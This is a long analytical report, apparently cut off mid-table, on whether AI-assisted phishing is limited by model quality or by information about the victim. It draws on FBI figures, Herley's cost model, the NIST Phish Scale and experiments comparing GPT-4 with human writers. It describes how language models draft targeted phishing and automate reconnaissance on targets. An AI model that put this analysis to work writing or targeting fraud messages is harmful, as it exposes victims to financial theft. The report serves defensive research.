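# Does AI-enabled misuse depend more on the model or on information about the victim?

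## What does an attacker need to know about a target?

Phishing is a form of fraud that uses deceptive emails, text messages or phone calls to get people to click a link, reveal credentials or send money. It predates modern AI, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write fluent phishing messages at very little cost. This raises the question of whether attackers are still limited more by the quality of the model or by what they know about the target.

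Suppose Dana, who pays the invoices at a regional museum, gets an email from an "Accounts Department" she has never heard of. It begins "Dear colleague", mentions an overdue invoice and asks her to pay it into a new bank account by the end of the day. Now suppose the request comes under the name of her supervisor, Ruth, instead. The invoice is the deposit for moving the collection into storage, a project that everyone in the office calls "CSM", and the contractor has supposedly changed banks. The sum, the account and the deadline are the same, and the English need not be any better.

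Both emails are phishing. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines phishing as an attempt to get sensitive data in which the perpetrator "masquerades as a legitimate business or reputable person", and people also use the word for requests for money. The first email is generic phishing, since it could go to ten thousand offices unchanged. The second is spear phishing, because someone wrote it for one recipient using information about her. If a thief had taken over Ruth's account and sent the second email from it, that would be lateral phishing, which comes from a compromised account inside the recipient's own organisation.

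Either version is also an attempt at business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to redirect a payment or obtain data. Despite the name, the thief does not have to break into a mailbox. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes home buyers who wired more than $449,000 after an email impersonating their attorneys. These labels overlap because one describes how closely the message fits one person, another where it comes from, and another what the sender wants.

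The story about the contractor's new bank is the pretext, the invented reason for the recipient to comply. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-written phishing, distinguishes the pretext from the requested action, the cues that press the reader to comply (such as a deadline), and the link or other device that makes the action possible. Ruth's name and "CSM" are part of the pretext and are examples of target-specific context, which is information about a particular victim or organisation that makes a deception fit their situation. A model's generic capability is what it can do for any user without such information, such as writing a polite, grammatical payment request.

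### The stages of a targeted deception

An attack on Dana begins with choosing her, whereas attackers running mass campaigns hardly select their targets. *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, 2020) measured more than 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails aimed at Gmail users. Risk varied with a person's demographics, location and email use, even though the campaigns looked indiscriminate at first glance. It also rose with past exposure in a data breach, according to CyberScoop's *42% of Gmail scams targeted American users, Google finds*, perhaps because leaked address lists circulate among criminals. Invoice fraud takes more selection, since the recipient must be able to move money. A model can supply the general knowledge that clerks pay invoices and directors approve them, but it is specific to this museum that Dana is the clerk and can pay a deposit without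 a second signature.

Reconnaissance is the gathering of information about the target. When the sources are public, security people call it open-source intelligence, or OSINT. Dana is not famous, so a model relying only on its training will have little or no information about her. It can sort and summarise documents that someone gives it, and with a search tool it can look for information about her itself. But it can find only what is in sources it can access, and the abbreviation "CSM" may never have been used outside the organisation.

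Writing the pretext is where a model contributes most. It can produce a plausible story in the right register, and then twenty variants of it. What it cannot do unaided is make the story true to Dana's working life. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, show what the missing facts look like. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model well behind today's best, write simulated phishing emails from four cumulative amounts of information:

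1. the recipient's employer
2. the recipient's name and job title as well
3. the recipient's responsibilities as well
4. the name of a coworker and a project the two share.

The model received a real colleague's name only at the last level, so it invented any personal names in the emails from lower levels. A fluent model will fill gaps with invented details, and the recipient is the person best placed to notice them. One participant doubted a message because it mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of the participant's job.

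However well written, the message must also come from an address that the museum's mail filter accepts. Chen and colleagues exclude delivery, web domain registration and credential harvesting from their review because these operations are separate from the text. An AI agent with the right tools might do some of that technical work, but the attacker also needs to know which channel Dana expects. Several participants in the study by Francia and colleagues distrusted an email because, at their workplace, such a request would have come by telephone or office chat.

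Suppose Dana writes back to ask whether this is the first CSM deposit or the second. A model can answer within seconds, at any hour, in Ruth's usual tone, but the attacker has to know how many deposits there are to get the answer right. Attackers followed up like this before language models were widely used. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who replied to recipients when they asked whether an email was genuine, and who deleted the traces from the hijacked mailbox so that its owner would not see them.

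Writing matters least in the last stage, when the attacker takes the money or access. A thief needs an account to receive the payment and a way to move the funds on before anyone freezes them. The FBI reports that in March 2025, a Missouri senior about to close on a property received instructions, apparently from the title company, to wire more than $1.3 million. The receiving account belonged to the victim of another scam, whom the thieves had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A model could have written the email, but the thieves had to know that a closing was near to time it, and they needed a stranger with a bank account who would follow their instructions.

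### Public context, internal context and a trusted position

In Dana's case, there are two kinds of information about the victim, though people often speak of them as one. A third advantage is easily mistaken for information.

Ruth's name and title are probably on the museum's staff page. That is public context, which anyone can find. The storage project may be public too, if the museum announced it. Internal context is information held inside the organisation, such as that the staff say "CSM", that the deposit is due this week, and that Dana pays on Ruth's word. An outsider can get it only by guessing, by asking someone, or through a leak or a break-in. A careless post or a data breach can turn internal context into public context.

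Control of Ruth's mailbox gives the thief access as well as internal context from her correspondence. A message from her real address looks genuine to Dana because it does come from Ruth's account, and the mail filter is less likely to stop it. Ho and colleagues stress that the attacker inherits the trust of both human recipients and conventional email protection. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) adds that a work account, unlike most personal ones, often gives the thief access to sensitive business data and an identity to use in attacking other employees.

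Ho and colleagues examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent in 2018. They identified 154 hijacked accounts and sorted the phishing sent from them into 180 incidents. Although the attackers could have taken names, projects and house style from each mailbox, only 13 incidents (7%) used content specific to the recipient or organisation, and three addressed recipients by name. Most used a shared document or a warning about the recipient's account, which would be plausible at almost any company. The mailbox seems to have been more useful for choosing recipients. In 44 of the 154 accounts, the attacker wrote to at least a third of the people the owner had recently emailed.

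So trust can help attacks succeed with very little tailoring, though it did not make these attacks efficient. Among attackers who took over further accounts, the median attacker gained one for every 542 colleagues they wrote to. The best needed about 26. Both figures may understate success, because the researchers could count a new victim only if the attacker then sent phishing emails from that account. The detector was also more likely to flag mailings with many recipients, so attacks on one or two people are probably missing from the sample.

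The date matters more than either of those. Ho and colleagues note that addressing hundreds of people individually would have required some form of automation, and that the attackers apparently did not think it worth the effort. A language model removes much of that effort for an attacker who is already inside the mailbox, but it does not explain how the attacker got in. When an attack from a hijacked account succeeds, the success cannot be attributed solely to better information, because the attacker also had access to the account.

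### Measuring whether a deception worked

Researchers and police measure success in at least four ways, and the figures are not interchangeable.

The click rate is the share of delivered messages whose link the recipient opened, unless a study counts otherwise. The data-entry rate is the share of recipients who typed credentials or other data into the linked page. It is normally lower than the click rate, because some people look at the page and leave. Both rates come from sending real or simulated messages to people's inboxes.

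Researchers measure stated intention by asking people what they would do with an email. Francia and colleagues told their 180 participants that the emails were simulated and had them choose between opening the link, investigating, deleting and reporting. This let the researchers use the names of real coworkers and projects without deceiving anyone at work. But a person who knows the email is fake, and has been asked to think about it, is not in the same position as Dana on a busy morning, and the researchers do not treat the answers as clicks. Stated intention is most useful for comparing versions of a message, and is a poor predictor of how many people would fall for any of them.

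Clicking a phishing link does not always lead to harm, because the browser may block the page, the visitor may grow suspicious, or the employer may reset the password in time. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) recorded 4.8 million victim visits to phishing pages over a year. Of the visitors the researchers could match to accounts at the organisation they worked with, 7.42% later suffered a fraudulent transaction there, which they regard as a lower bound. This rate covers only people who reached the page, so if 100 of 1,000 recipients clicked and the same rate held, about seven would lose money in this way. The fraud came 5.19 days after the visit on average, which gives a bank some time to act, although the fastest cases took less than an hour.

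A click rate can also miss harm altogether. The email to Dana contains no link, so a study that counts clicks will not record the harm if she pays the invoice.

Money lost is closest to what people care about, and it can diverge widely from the number of attacks. For 2025 the FBI lists 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity), with losses of about $216 million, or roughly $1,100 per complaint. Business email compromise brought 24,768 complaints and losses of about $3.05 billion, or roughly $123,000 per complaint. Some of the gap arises because each complaint gets only one crime type, so a theft that began with a phishing email may appear under another heading. Even so, a few well-placed payment requests can cost far more than many generic ones.

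Loss figures are also imperfect because stolen money is sometimes recovered. The FBI's public notice *Business Email Compromise* (2024) puts the "exposed" loss from this fraud at $55.5 billion worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023. The FBI also urges victims to ask their bank for an immediate recall of the funds. In the 3,900 cases of all kinds that the bureau's recovery team took up in 2025, banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take, or 58%. Those cases were reported early enough to attempt a freeze, so the share for fraud in general is surely lower.

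The loss figures also provide little information about AI. The FBI notes that criminals can use chat generators to quickly write official-sounding emails in the style of a company's chief executive, and cloned voices to request payments. Only 135 of the 2025 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI, with losses of about $30 million, around 1% of all losses from that crime. But the count depends on victims noticing AI, and Dana would have no way of telling whether a person or a model had written to her.

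Every successful attack on her needs competent writing, facts about the museum, a way to reach her and a way to collect the proceeds. One of these inputs is a bottleneck if it is so scarce that more of the others would add little. Which of them is scarce for a real attacker, and does AI change that?

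## What does the bottleneck argument claim?

According to the bottleneck argument, persuasive writing used to be scarce, but language models have made it plentiful, so lack of knowledge about the particular victim now limits an attacker. People use the argument to support three claims that differ quite a bit in strength.

The weak version is that information about the victim makes an attack more likely to succeed. If the same model writes Dana two emails, the first based only on the fact that she works in an office and the second also using details about Ruth and the storage project, the second should be more likely to work. An experiment would refute this if it gave true, relevant facts to the writers of some emails and not others, kept everything else the same, and found no difference in success. The facts have to be true and relevant because Francia and colleagues found that vague or mistaken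 details make people suspicious.

The moderate version claims that, with today's models, more context adds more harm than more capability does. Refuting it would require showing that an attacker who has a current model and some public facts would cause greater losses with a better model than with better information. This is difficult because capability and information have no common unit. It is unclear, for example, whether the step from one generation of models to the next is larger or smaller than the step from knowing Dana's job title to knowing her current project. The fairest unit is probably what each step costs the attacker. If an attacker gains more by spending $100 on a better model than by spending it on research on the victim, the moderate version is false for that attacker.

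The strong version of the bottleneck argument is that better models barely help attackers who have no information about the victim. It would be false if generic phishing emails from a strong model clearly worked better than those from a weak one. A thorough test would include emails in which the model invents names and projects, since plausible guesses might make up for some of the missing facts.

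The argument depends on how one counts facts that the model finds for itself. A model with a search tool might get Ruth's name from the staff page. If that counts as capability, the strong version fails as soon as the search works, because the better model has supplied the context. It is clearer to count Ruth's name as context, whoever found it, and the ability to find it as a capability that makes context easier to get. The strong version may then be true, but a better model could still help someone who starts out knowing nothing about the victim to do harm.

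### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs complements if having more of one increases the gain from the other, and substitutes if it reduces that gain. This table uses invented success rates to show the difference.

| What the attacker has | Success rate if the inputs are complements | Success rate if they are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, little context | 1% | 1% |
| Weak model, much context | 3% | 9% |
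| Strong model, little context | 2% | 8% |
| Strong model, much context | 12% | 10% |

In the column for complements, an attacker who starts with a weak model and little context gains two percentage points from more context and one from a better model, so context matters more. But a thief who already reads Ruth's mail and writes poor English has plenty of context and a weak model. His knowledge of the museum adds only two points to his success rate, while a better model would raise it from 3% to 12%, so his bottleneck is the writing. For someone with a strong model and no idea who works at the museum, the bottleneck is context, which would add ten points.

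Whether context matters more therefore depends on the attacker's starting point. The moderate version specifies today's models, and it is plausible if most attackers can now write well enough. Capability used to be the bottleneck for fraudsters who could not write a credible payment request in the victim's language. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes generative AI as a likely contributor to the worldwide rise in attempts at business email compromise, because its translations also capture regional context and tone.

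The table also shows that the strong version does not imply the moderate one. If the 2% in the complements column were 1%, a better model would add nothing without context, but the thief in Ruth's mailbox would still gain nine points from a better model.

Even the original 2% is a problem for the strong version of the argument. An attacker who sends a million emails would get 10,000 more successes from a gain of one percentage point. Whether a gain is negligible depends on how many messages attackers send, and they send generic phishing emails in very large numbers.

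If the inputs are substitutes, an attacker with either one can do most of what an attacker with both can do. For instance, a strong model's general knowledge of how offices work might replace some research on the victim. A stock pretext, such as the shared documents in the attacks Ho and colleagues studied, might also replace some of it.

Safeguards depend on whether the model and context are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, removing one achieves little because the attacker can rely on the other. Removing either prevents most of the harm if they are complements. The best-equipped attacker's rate falls from 12% to 2% without context, and to 3% without the strong model. So even if context is the bottleneck, restricting models is not necessarily pointless. The choice of safeguard also depends on which input defenders can keep from attackers.

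The results of one large field experiment at a university look more like the complements column. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found that personalisation by a language model nearly tripled the click rate compared with generic emails, whether people or a model had written the generic ones. Emails that people personalised did better still, which the researchers take as a sign that more capable models could raise the rate further. On that reading, the quality of the writer mattered little for generic emails and a good deal for personalised ones, although the people may also have been better at choosing which facts to use.

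### When a victim is worth researching

Success rates don't include the attacker's costs. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010), who worked at Microsoft Research, asked why most internet users escape harm even though they neglect basic precautions. Herley concluded that the attacker's costs explain it.

A scalable attack, such as generic phishing, costs almost the same however many people it reaches. A targeted attack takes effort for each person, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much. In both cases, the attacker's revenue is the number of people attacked multiplied by the share who fall for the attack and the average value of a success.

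Herley's example is a spam campaign of 350 million emails that earned about $2,800. Suppose the campaign also cost $2,800, so the spammer broke even. An attacker who put an hour of work at the minimum wage into each target could reach 386 people for the same money. To earn as much as the spammer, she needs a higher success rate, richer victims or both. If she reaches a ten-thousandth as many people and each victim yields a thousand times as much, she needs ten times the spammer's success rate.

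Herley doubted that a higher success rate alone could make up for reaching far fewer people. He cited an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing and 72% for a targeted version, a 4.5-fold improvement. That helps little if the attacker reaches only a hundred-thousandth as many people. She needs victims of well above average value, and to find them, value must be concentrated, with a few people worth far more than the rest, and visible, so that she can tell who they are. Dana meets both conditions, since most of the museum's payments go through her and her job title reveals this.

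From this one can derive when it pays to personalise a message. Let *p* be the chance that a generic message succeeds, *q* the chance that a personalised one does, *V* the value of a success to the attacker, and *c* the cost of researching one target. Sending costs about the same either way, so it drops out of the comparison. A generic message brings in *pV* on average, and a personalised one brings in *qV* − *c*. Personalising pays when the second amount is larger, which means:

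(*q* − *p*) × *V* > *c*

Researching targets is profitable only if the gain in success probability, times the value of a success, exceeds the cost of research per target. In the spam campaign, the average email earned $0.000008. Making it 4.5 times as effective would add $0.000028, so the research would have to cost less than three thousandths of a cent per recipient. No human researcher could work at that price, so Herley concluded that personalisation on this scale would have to be entirely automated. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives an everyday example. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

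Now suppose research becomes cheap and nothing else changes. In the complements column of the table, context raises the success rate of an attacker with a strong model from 2% to 12%. With that gain of ten percentage points, research that costs $50 per person pays only for victims worth more than $500, while research that costs five cents pays for anyone worth more than 50 cents. Dana, who can send a $40,000 deposit, was worth researching at either price, but a volunteer in the museum shop who might be talked into buying $100 of gift cards is worth researching only at the lower one. Targeted fraud could therefore spread to people who weren't worth targeting before, even if each message is no more persuasive. An experiment that measures only the success rate per message would not detect this. A cost of five cents is plausible, since Czybik and colleagues put theirs at about three cents per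 email.

The condition assumes that the attacker has already chosen the victim, but information also helps the attacker choose. In a later article, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley considers an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, in a population where only one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim. To reach that success rate, the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. A model that reads staff pages cheaply could help find such a feature before it writes any messages.

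The same article also discusses the difficulty of turning access into money, which may limit the whole business. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen funds and forward them in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule can be used only once or twice, so Herley identifies recruiting them as the limiting factor in stealing bank passwords. If that is still so, easier research might change which victims thieves choose without greatly increasing the total they steal.

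### The claim in writing on AI

Before language models could write a good email, writers on AI already worried that machines would make it easier to research victims. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of the field, noted that the most advanced spear phishing took skilled labour because someone had to find valuable targets, research their social and professional networks, and write a message that was plausible in that setting. If machines could do part of this work, more attackers could carry out such attacks, and they might become "less discriminate in their choice of targets". In Herley's condition, this change corresponds to a smaller *c*.

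An experiment from the same year suggested that phishing can work even when the writing is quite crude. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a system that used a simple neural network to send phishing tweets tailored to each target. The tweets were short and unsophisticated, but they drew clicks at a rate similar to a human operator's. The experiment was small, and bad writing is hard to notice in a tweet.

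The best-known early evidence for the bottleneck argument is a paragraph in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model in March 2023. OpenAI had asked outside experts to test whether GPT-4 improved on existing tools for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). They found that it was not a "ready-made upgrade", because it struggled to list targets and to use recent information to make phishing more effective. But "with the appropriate background knowledge about a target", it was effective at drafting realistic content, and one expert used it to write targeted emails to a company's employees. The section on influence operations has a similar finding, that GPT-4 could produce realistic messages when given personal information about the target.

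This supports the weak version and shows where GPT-4 fell short. It does not test the moderate version, because OpenAI reported neither success rates nor how an older model would have done with the same background. The finding is also three and a half years old. GPT-4 did not improve on existing reconnaissance tools, but in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues report that their automated tool produced accurate profiles of targets in 88% of cases.

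Anderljung and Hazell made a more general version of the argument. They pointed out that some misuse of AI is feasible only when combined with something other than AI. A toxin design is useless without the ingredients, and fake political posts need accounts that look authentic. They also suggested depriving attackers of information that would make their misuse more effective. For spear phishing, however, they proposed monitoring access to models and investigating suspicious users. They conceded that a phishing email can look much like marketing, which is a separate problem from the attacker's lack of information about the victim.

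By 2025 researchers were explicitly calling information a bottleneck. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, used detailed records of real attacks to draw up an initial list of bottlenecks. For phishing, it lists three: gathering information about the target, creating the malicious link or attachment, and getting it to the target. It does not list writing a persuasive text. But the paper also predicts that AI will ease the shortage of information by quickly collecting and analysing public material.

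Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that until now, an attacker could put great effort into one valuable target or use the same crude attack on millions, but could almost never do both. Tailoring an attack took human labour, and language models can replace much of it. The researchers also argue that attacks can stay profitable despite the model's mistakes. If details the model made up cause 10% of attempts to fail, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. Their argument is about software flaws, but it partly applies to phishing. A wrong project name in an email may lose the attacker one victim out of many, unless that person warns the whole office.

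The research institute BIFOLD, where some of Czybik's team work, drew the same conclusion from their experiment. It said that criminals used to have to research each target by hand, and "that barrier is now vanishing". Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* likewise argues that AI drastically cuts the cost of spear phishing because it can automate gathering information as well as writing the messages. Both sources agree that context is valuable but deny that it will stay scarce.

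Francia and colleagues argue that cheap drafting does not make every message convincing, because the pretext still has to fit the recipient's work, involve plausible relationships and avoid details that expose it as false. This is compatible with falling research costs if the facts that make a message fit are mostly internal. For example, a model can collect Dana's job title and Ruth's name for pennies, but it may not be able to find "CSM".

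Others doubt that there is a single bottleneck, or that it lies in the message. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* attributes the success of AI-assisted phishing to a combination of realistic content, better targeting and automated infrastructure. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) assessed the evidence that freely available models add to such risks, and criticised earlier work on AI-written spear phishing for neglecting the existing defences in email services and operating systems. If those defences stop most messages before anyone reads them, an attacker may gain more from evading the defences than from a better model or more information about Dana.

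## Which matters more to the recipient, the writing or the fit with their situation?

In experiments that allow a comparison, how well a message fit the recipient's situation has usually affected its success more than which of two competent writers wrote it. But few of these experiments changed only one thing at a time, and one of the best controlled is more than twenty years old.

### The same email from a friend and from a stranger

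The success rates of 16% and 72% that Herley cited come from an experiment at Indiana University in April 2005. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (*Social Phishing*, 2005) sent students an email with a link to a login page outside the university's web domain. The same message appeared to come from a friend for some students and from an invented person with a university address for others.

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the student entered a valid university username and password. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 349 of 487 students did so (72%), compared with 15 of 94 (16%) when it came from a stranger. The message was the same in both cases, so better writing cannot explain the gap.

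The stranger's email came from a university address, which the researchers suspect made it more effective, so ordinary bulk phishing might have done worse than 16%. They also picked students who had published a lot about themselves online, so the 72% may not hold for students in general. A friend's name is a fact about the recipient, but it also draws on the recipient's trust in that friend. The choice of friend mattered too, since men gave up their password in 68% of cases when the friend was a woman and in 53% when the friend was a man.

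In a third mailing, the researchers meant to add more context by having a friend appear to forward a message from a group of friends, but a coding error sent the message to the person who was supposed to be its author. Even so, 139 of 260 recipients (53%) entered their password. That is well below the 72% for the simple message from a friend, which fits the later finding by Francia and colleagues that mistaken details arouse suspicion. But it is still more than three times the rate for the message from a stranger.

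According to *Social Phishing*, the team gathered the facts behind these emails with ordinary web scripts, which collected tens of thousands of friendships from social network sites. In 2005, 17 years before ChatGPT, the research cost *c* in Herley's condition was already close to zero for this kind of fact. But a script at that time could not write a different message around each friendship.

In a laboratory study published in *Applied Ergonomics* in 2023, Xu, Singh and Rajivan varied how much the writers of spear phishing emails knew about their targets. Participants in their simulation, SpearSim, either wrote the emails or received them. Recipients in the high-information condition were about three times as vulnerable, and the better-informed writers could impersonate people and tell stories that made sense in the target's life. The study comes close to testing the weak version of the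 bottleneck argument, although all the writers were human and people in a laboratory are not protecting their own accounts.

### Scoring a message's fit with a workplace

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails as training. NIST lists click rates from 3.2% to 49.3% for ten exercises, and a low rate may mean that the staff were careful or that the email was easy to spot. To tell these apart, Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), in *A Phish Scale*, proposed a way to rate how hard an email is to recognise as phishing. The NIST Phish Scale combines two ratings. One is a count of "cues" in the email, such as spelling mistakes, odd sender addresses and threats. The other, "premise alignment", is a rating of how well the pretext fits the recipients' work and expectations.

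The idea came from an earlier NIST study of staff reactions to training emails. People whose work matched the pretext paid attention to the convincing details and ignored or discounted the suspicious ones, while other staff were more likely to notice what was wrong. An email about an unpaid invoice looks strange to someone who never handles invoices, but not to Dana, who handles them all day. If good fit makes people overlook flaws, it can partly substitute for good writing.

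In the original paper, the researchers judged premise alignment as high, medium or low. NIST researchers later replaced this with a numerical score, which Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, explain step by step. Someone who knows the workplace gives each of five elements a score of 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, adds up the first four and subtracts the fifth. This is how the two emails to Dana might score:

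| Element | Email from the "Accounts Department" | Email under Ruth's name |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates a workplace process | 2 | 6 |
| Is relevant to the recipient's work | 6 | 8 |
| Fits current events, at work or outside | 0 | 8 |
| Raises concern about what happens if she does not act | 4 | 4 |
| Has been the subject of training or warnings (subtracted) | 4 | 4 |
| **Premise alignment** | **8** | **22** |

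The total can range from −8 to 32. A score of 10 or below counts as weak alignment, 11 to 17 as medium, and 18 or more as strong. Ruth's name and the storage project therefore raise the email from weak to strong alignment.

The rater then combines this category with the number of cues. Up to eight cues count as few, nine to 14 as some, and 15 or more as many. An email with many cues and weak alignment is rated "least difficult". With few cues, it would be "moderately difficult", and with strong alignment as well, it would be "very difficult". On this scale, cleaning up an email full of flaws makes it about one level harder to detect, and so does making a poorly fitting email fit well. But the levels reflect the researchers' judgement and NIST's earlier findings, so they are not independent evidence that writing and fit matter equally.

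Premise alignment is also not quite the same as target-specific context. An email about Christmas deliveries scores points in December without any research on the target, and one element of the score concerns fear of the consequences. The cue count also covers more than the writing, since a model can correct the spelling but cannot make a false sender address genuine. Posing as a colleague or supervisor counts as a cue, which moves the email towards "easier to detect", although it can also raise the email's alignment.

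### How well does the score predict clicks?

Steves and colleagues applied the scale to seven training exercises at NIST:

| Pretext | Cues | Premise alignment | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety notice from the director's supposed Gmail address | 7 | High | 49.3% |
| Warning about visits to forbidden websites | 14 | High | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | 8 | High | 20.5% |
| New voicemail | 11 | Medium | 11.6% |
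| Valentine's card | 13 | Low | 11.0% |
| Order confirmation | 18 | Medium | 9.1% |
| Compromised security token | 12 | Medium | 8.7% |

The three emails with high alignment drew the most clicks. The website warning and the Valentine's card had almost the same number of cues, yet people clicked on the warning four times as often. That suggests fit mattered more than visible flaws, but the warning also threatened disciplinary action, and the two emails had different audiences. Most of the exercises, including the warning, went to 64 to 73 people in a single unit. The Valentine's card went to nearly 5,000 staff, and any one pretext is less likely to fit a group that large.

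Seven exercises are too few to validate a scale, especially since the researchers used the click rates from these same exercises to decide how many cues count as few, some or many. The score also did not separate low from medium alignment, since the Valentine's card, rated low, had a slightly higher click rate than two of the medium emails.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested the scale on far more people. Each of 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company received one of 19 simulated phishing emails. Security staff at the company had rated the emails beforehand. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones.

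The difficulty ratings predicted which emails would draw more clicks, but they were little help in predicting which employees would click, because difficulty accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in clicking. Even when an email was rated hard, 85% of the people who got it didn't click.

The experiment cannot show how much of the doubling was due to fit. The hard emails had both fewer cues and higher alignment than the easy ones, so writing and fit improved together. Rozema and Davis also question whether the scale will remain useful for AI-written phishing, which lacks the traditional flaws. If every email has few cues, only the alignment part of the score can distinguish one email from another.

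### GPT-4 against a communications professional

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues varied both the writer and the situation in the same experiment. They worked with the security team of a large public university, which sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees, more than a third of them in student jobs. Each employee received one of six emails. GPT-4, by now an old model, wrote three, and a professional with a background in communications wrote the other three from the same instructions.

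The emails used three scenarios, all based on attacks that the security team had seen:

- A supervisor asks a direct report to enter some information about professional development.
- A central university address invites staff to reserve glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse.
- An employee whom the recipient does not know offers remote work.

All the emails appeared to come from inside the university and bypassed its mail filters, so the experiment simulated lateral phishing. The security team recorded who opened the email, who clicked and who entered data on the linked page.

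| Scenario | Writer | Recipients | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Human | 1,541 | 62.0% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Supervisor | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 61.7% | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse | Human | 1,591 | 36.1% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Eclipse | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 40.4% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | Human | 1,520 | 54.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Job offer | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 47.4% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
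| **All three** | **Human** | **4,652** | **50.7%** | **10.9%** | **4.8%** |
| **All three** | **GPT-4** | **4,477** | **49.8%** | **12.2%** | **5.4%** |

In the last two rows, replacing the professional writer with GPT-4 raised the click rate from 10.9% to 12.2% and the data-entry rate from 4.8% to 5.4%. The paper marks the difference in clicks as statistically significant, but its reported test result corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. There may have been no overall difference between the writers.

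Across both writers, the job offer drew clicks from 141 of 3,028 recipients (4.7%), and the supervisor's request drew clicks from 652 of 3,031 (21.5%). The data-entry rate was 1.1% for the job offer and 10.9% for the supervisor's request. Changing the scenario therefore moved the click rate by about 17 percentage points, compared with just over one point for changing the writer.

Among people who opened the email, 35% clicked on the supervisor's request and 9% on the job offer, so the gap between scenarios did not arise only because people were more willing to open an email from their supervisor.

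The supervisor scenario required knowing only whom each recipient reported to, which the university made public in its organisational charts and directory. If that fact was responsible for most of the difference, it mattered far more to the attacker than the choice between GPT-4 and a professional writer.

### Does the experiment isolate what the attacker knew?

The comparison is less decisive than those numbers make it look, because the supervisor's request and the job offer differ in more than the information behind them. Their topics differ, and one comes from a person with authority over the recipient while the other comes from a stranger. Job offers were also the most common phishing attack at this university, where the security team sends out a weekly warning about current scams. Some employees may have recognised the job offer because they had seen others like it.

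An email's topic alone can make a large difference to how many people click. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), each of three phishing emails went to 450 students. The email about PayPal drew clicks from 45% of recipients, the one about the university's IT department from 42%, and the one about Quadmania, a campus festival, from 78%. An attacker would need to research the university to know about the festival, but not the individual students.

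Bethany and colleagues also tested only one email for each combination of writer and scenario. Each email went to more than 1,400 people, so its click rate is precise, but a differently worded request from a supervisor might have done much better or worse. The two writers' supervisor emails got almost the same click rate as each other, and so did their job offers, which provides a small check on the effect of wording.

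The internal address is harder to discount. Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 filled in a questionnaire. They gave an average of 4.77 out of 5 to the statement that the internal address had influenced their decision to trust the email. Relevance to their interests scored 4.35 and urgency 3.43. Few people chose to reply, but their answers suggest that the attacker's apparent position inside the university mattered at least as much as anything in the text. An outsider who learns from public information that Dana reports to Ruth, but cannot write from Ruth's address, should not expect the same 21.5%.

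The experiment also did not test how well a model uses personal information, because GPT-4 received none. It wrote one generic email for each scenario, and the security team's software filled in details such as employees' names. Mentioning what each person was working on might have raised the click rate further, and one writer might have used such facts better than the other.

The study also covered a narrower range of writers than of scenarios. The researchers chose the professional to represent the upper end of human skill, so both writers were good, while the scenarios ran from a stranger's job offer to a request from the boss. Comparing a supervisor's request in broken English with one from GPT-4 might have made the writer look far more important. The result therefore applies to attackers who can already write well or have a model that can. For them, switching to another good writer brought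 little benefit. This fits the moderate version of the bottleneck argument but does not test it directly, since nobody compared a better model with better information at the same cost.

The researchers also edited the professional's drafts slightly to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. They kept each writer's style, but a gifted writer's advantage may lie partly in choosing those four features.

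### Evidence from who clicked on what

Another comparison in the paper avoids some of these problems. The researchers report separate results for the 1,386 employees who supervise someone. These employees received the same six emails as everyone else, so only the recipients differ, while the text, topic and sending address stay the same.

| Scenario (both writers) | Click rate among employees who supervise others | Click rate among all other employees |
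|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 19.0% | 22.0% |
| Eclipse | 13.7% | 7.5% |
| Job offer | 0.7% | 5.3% |

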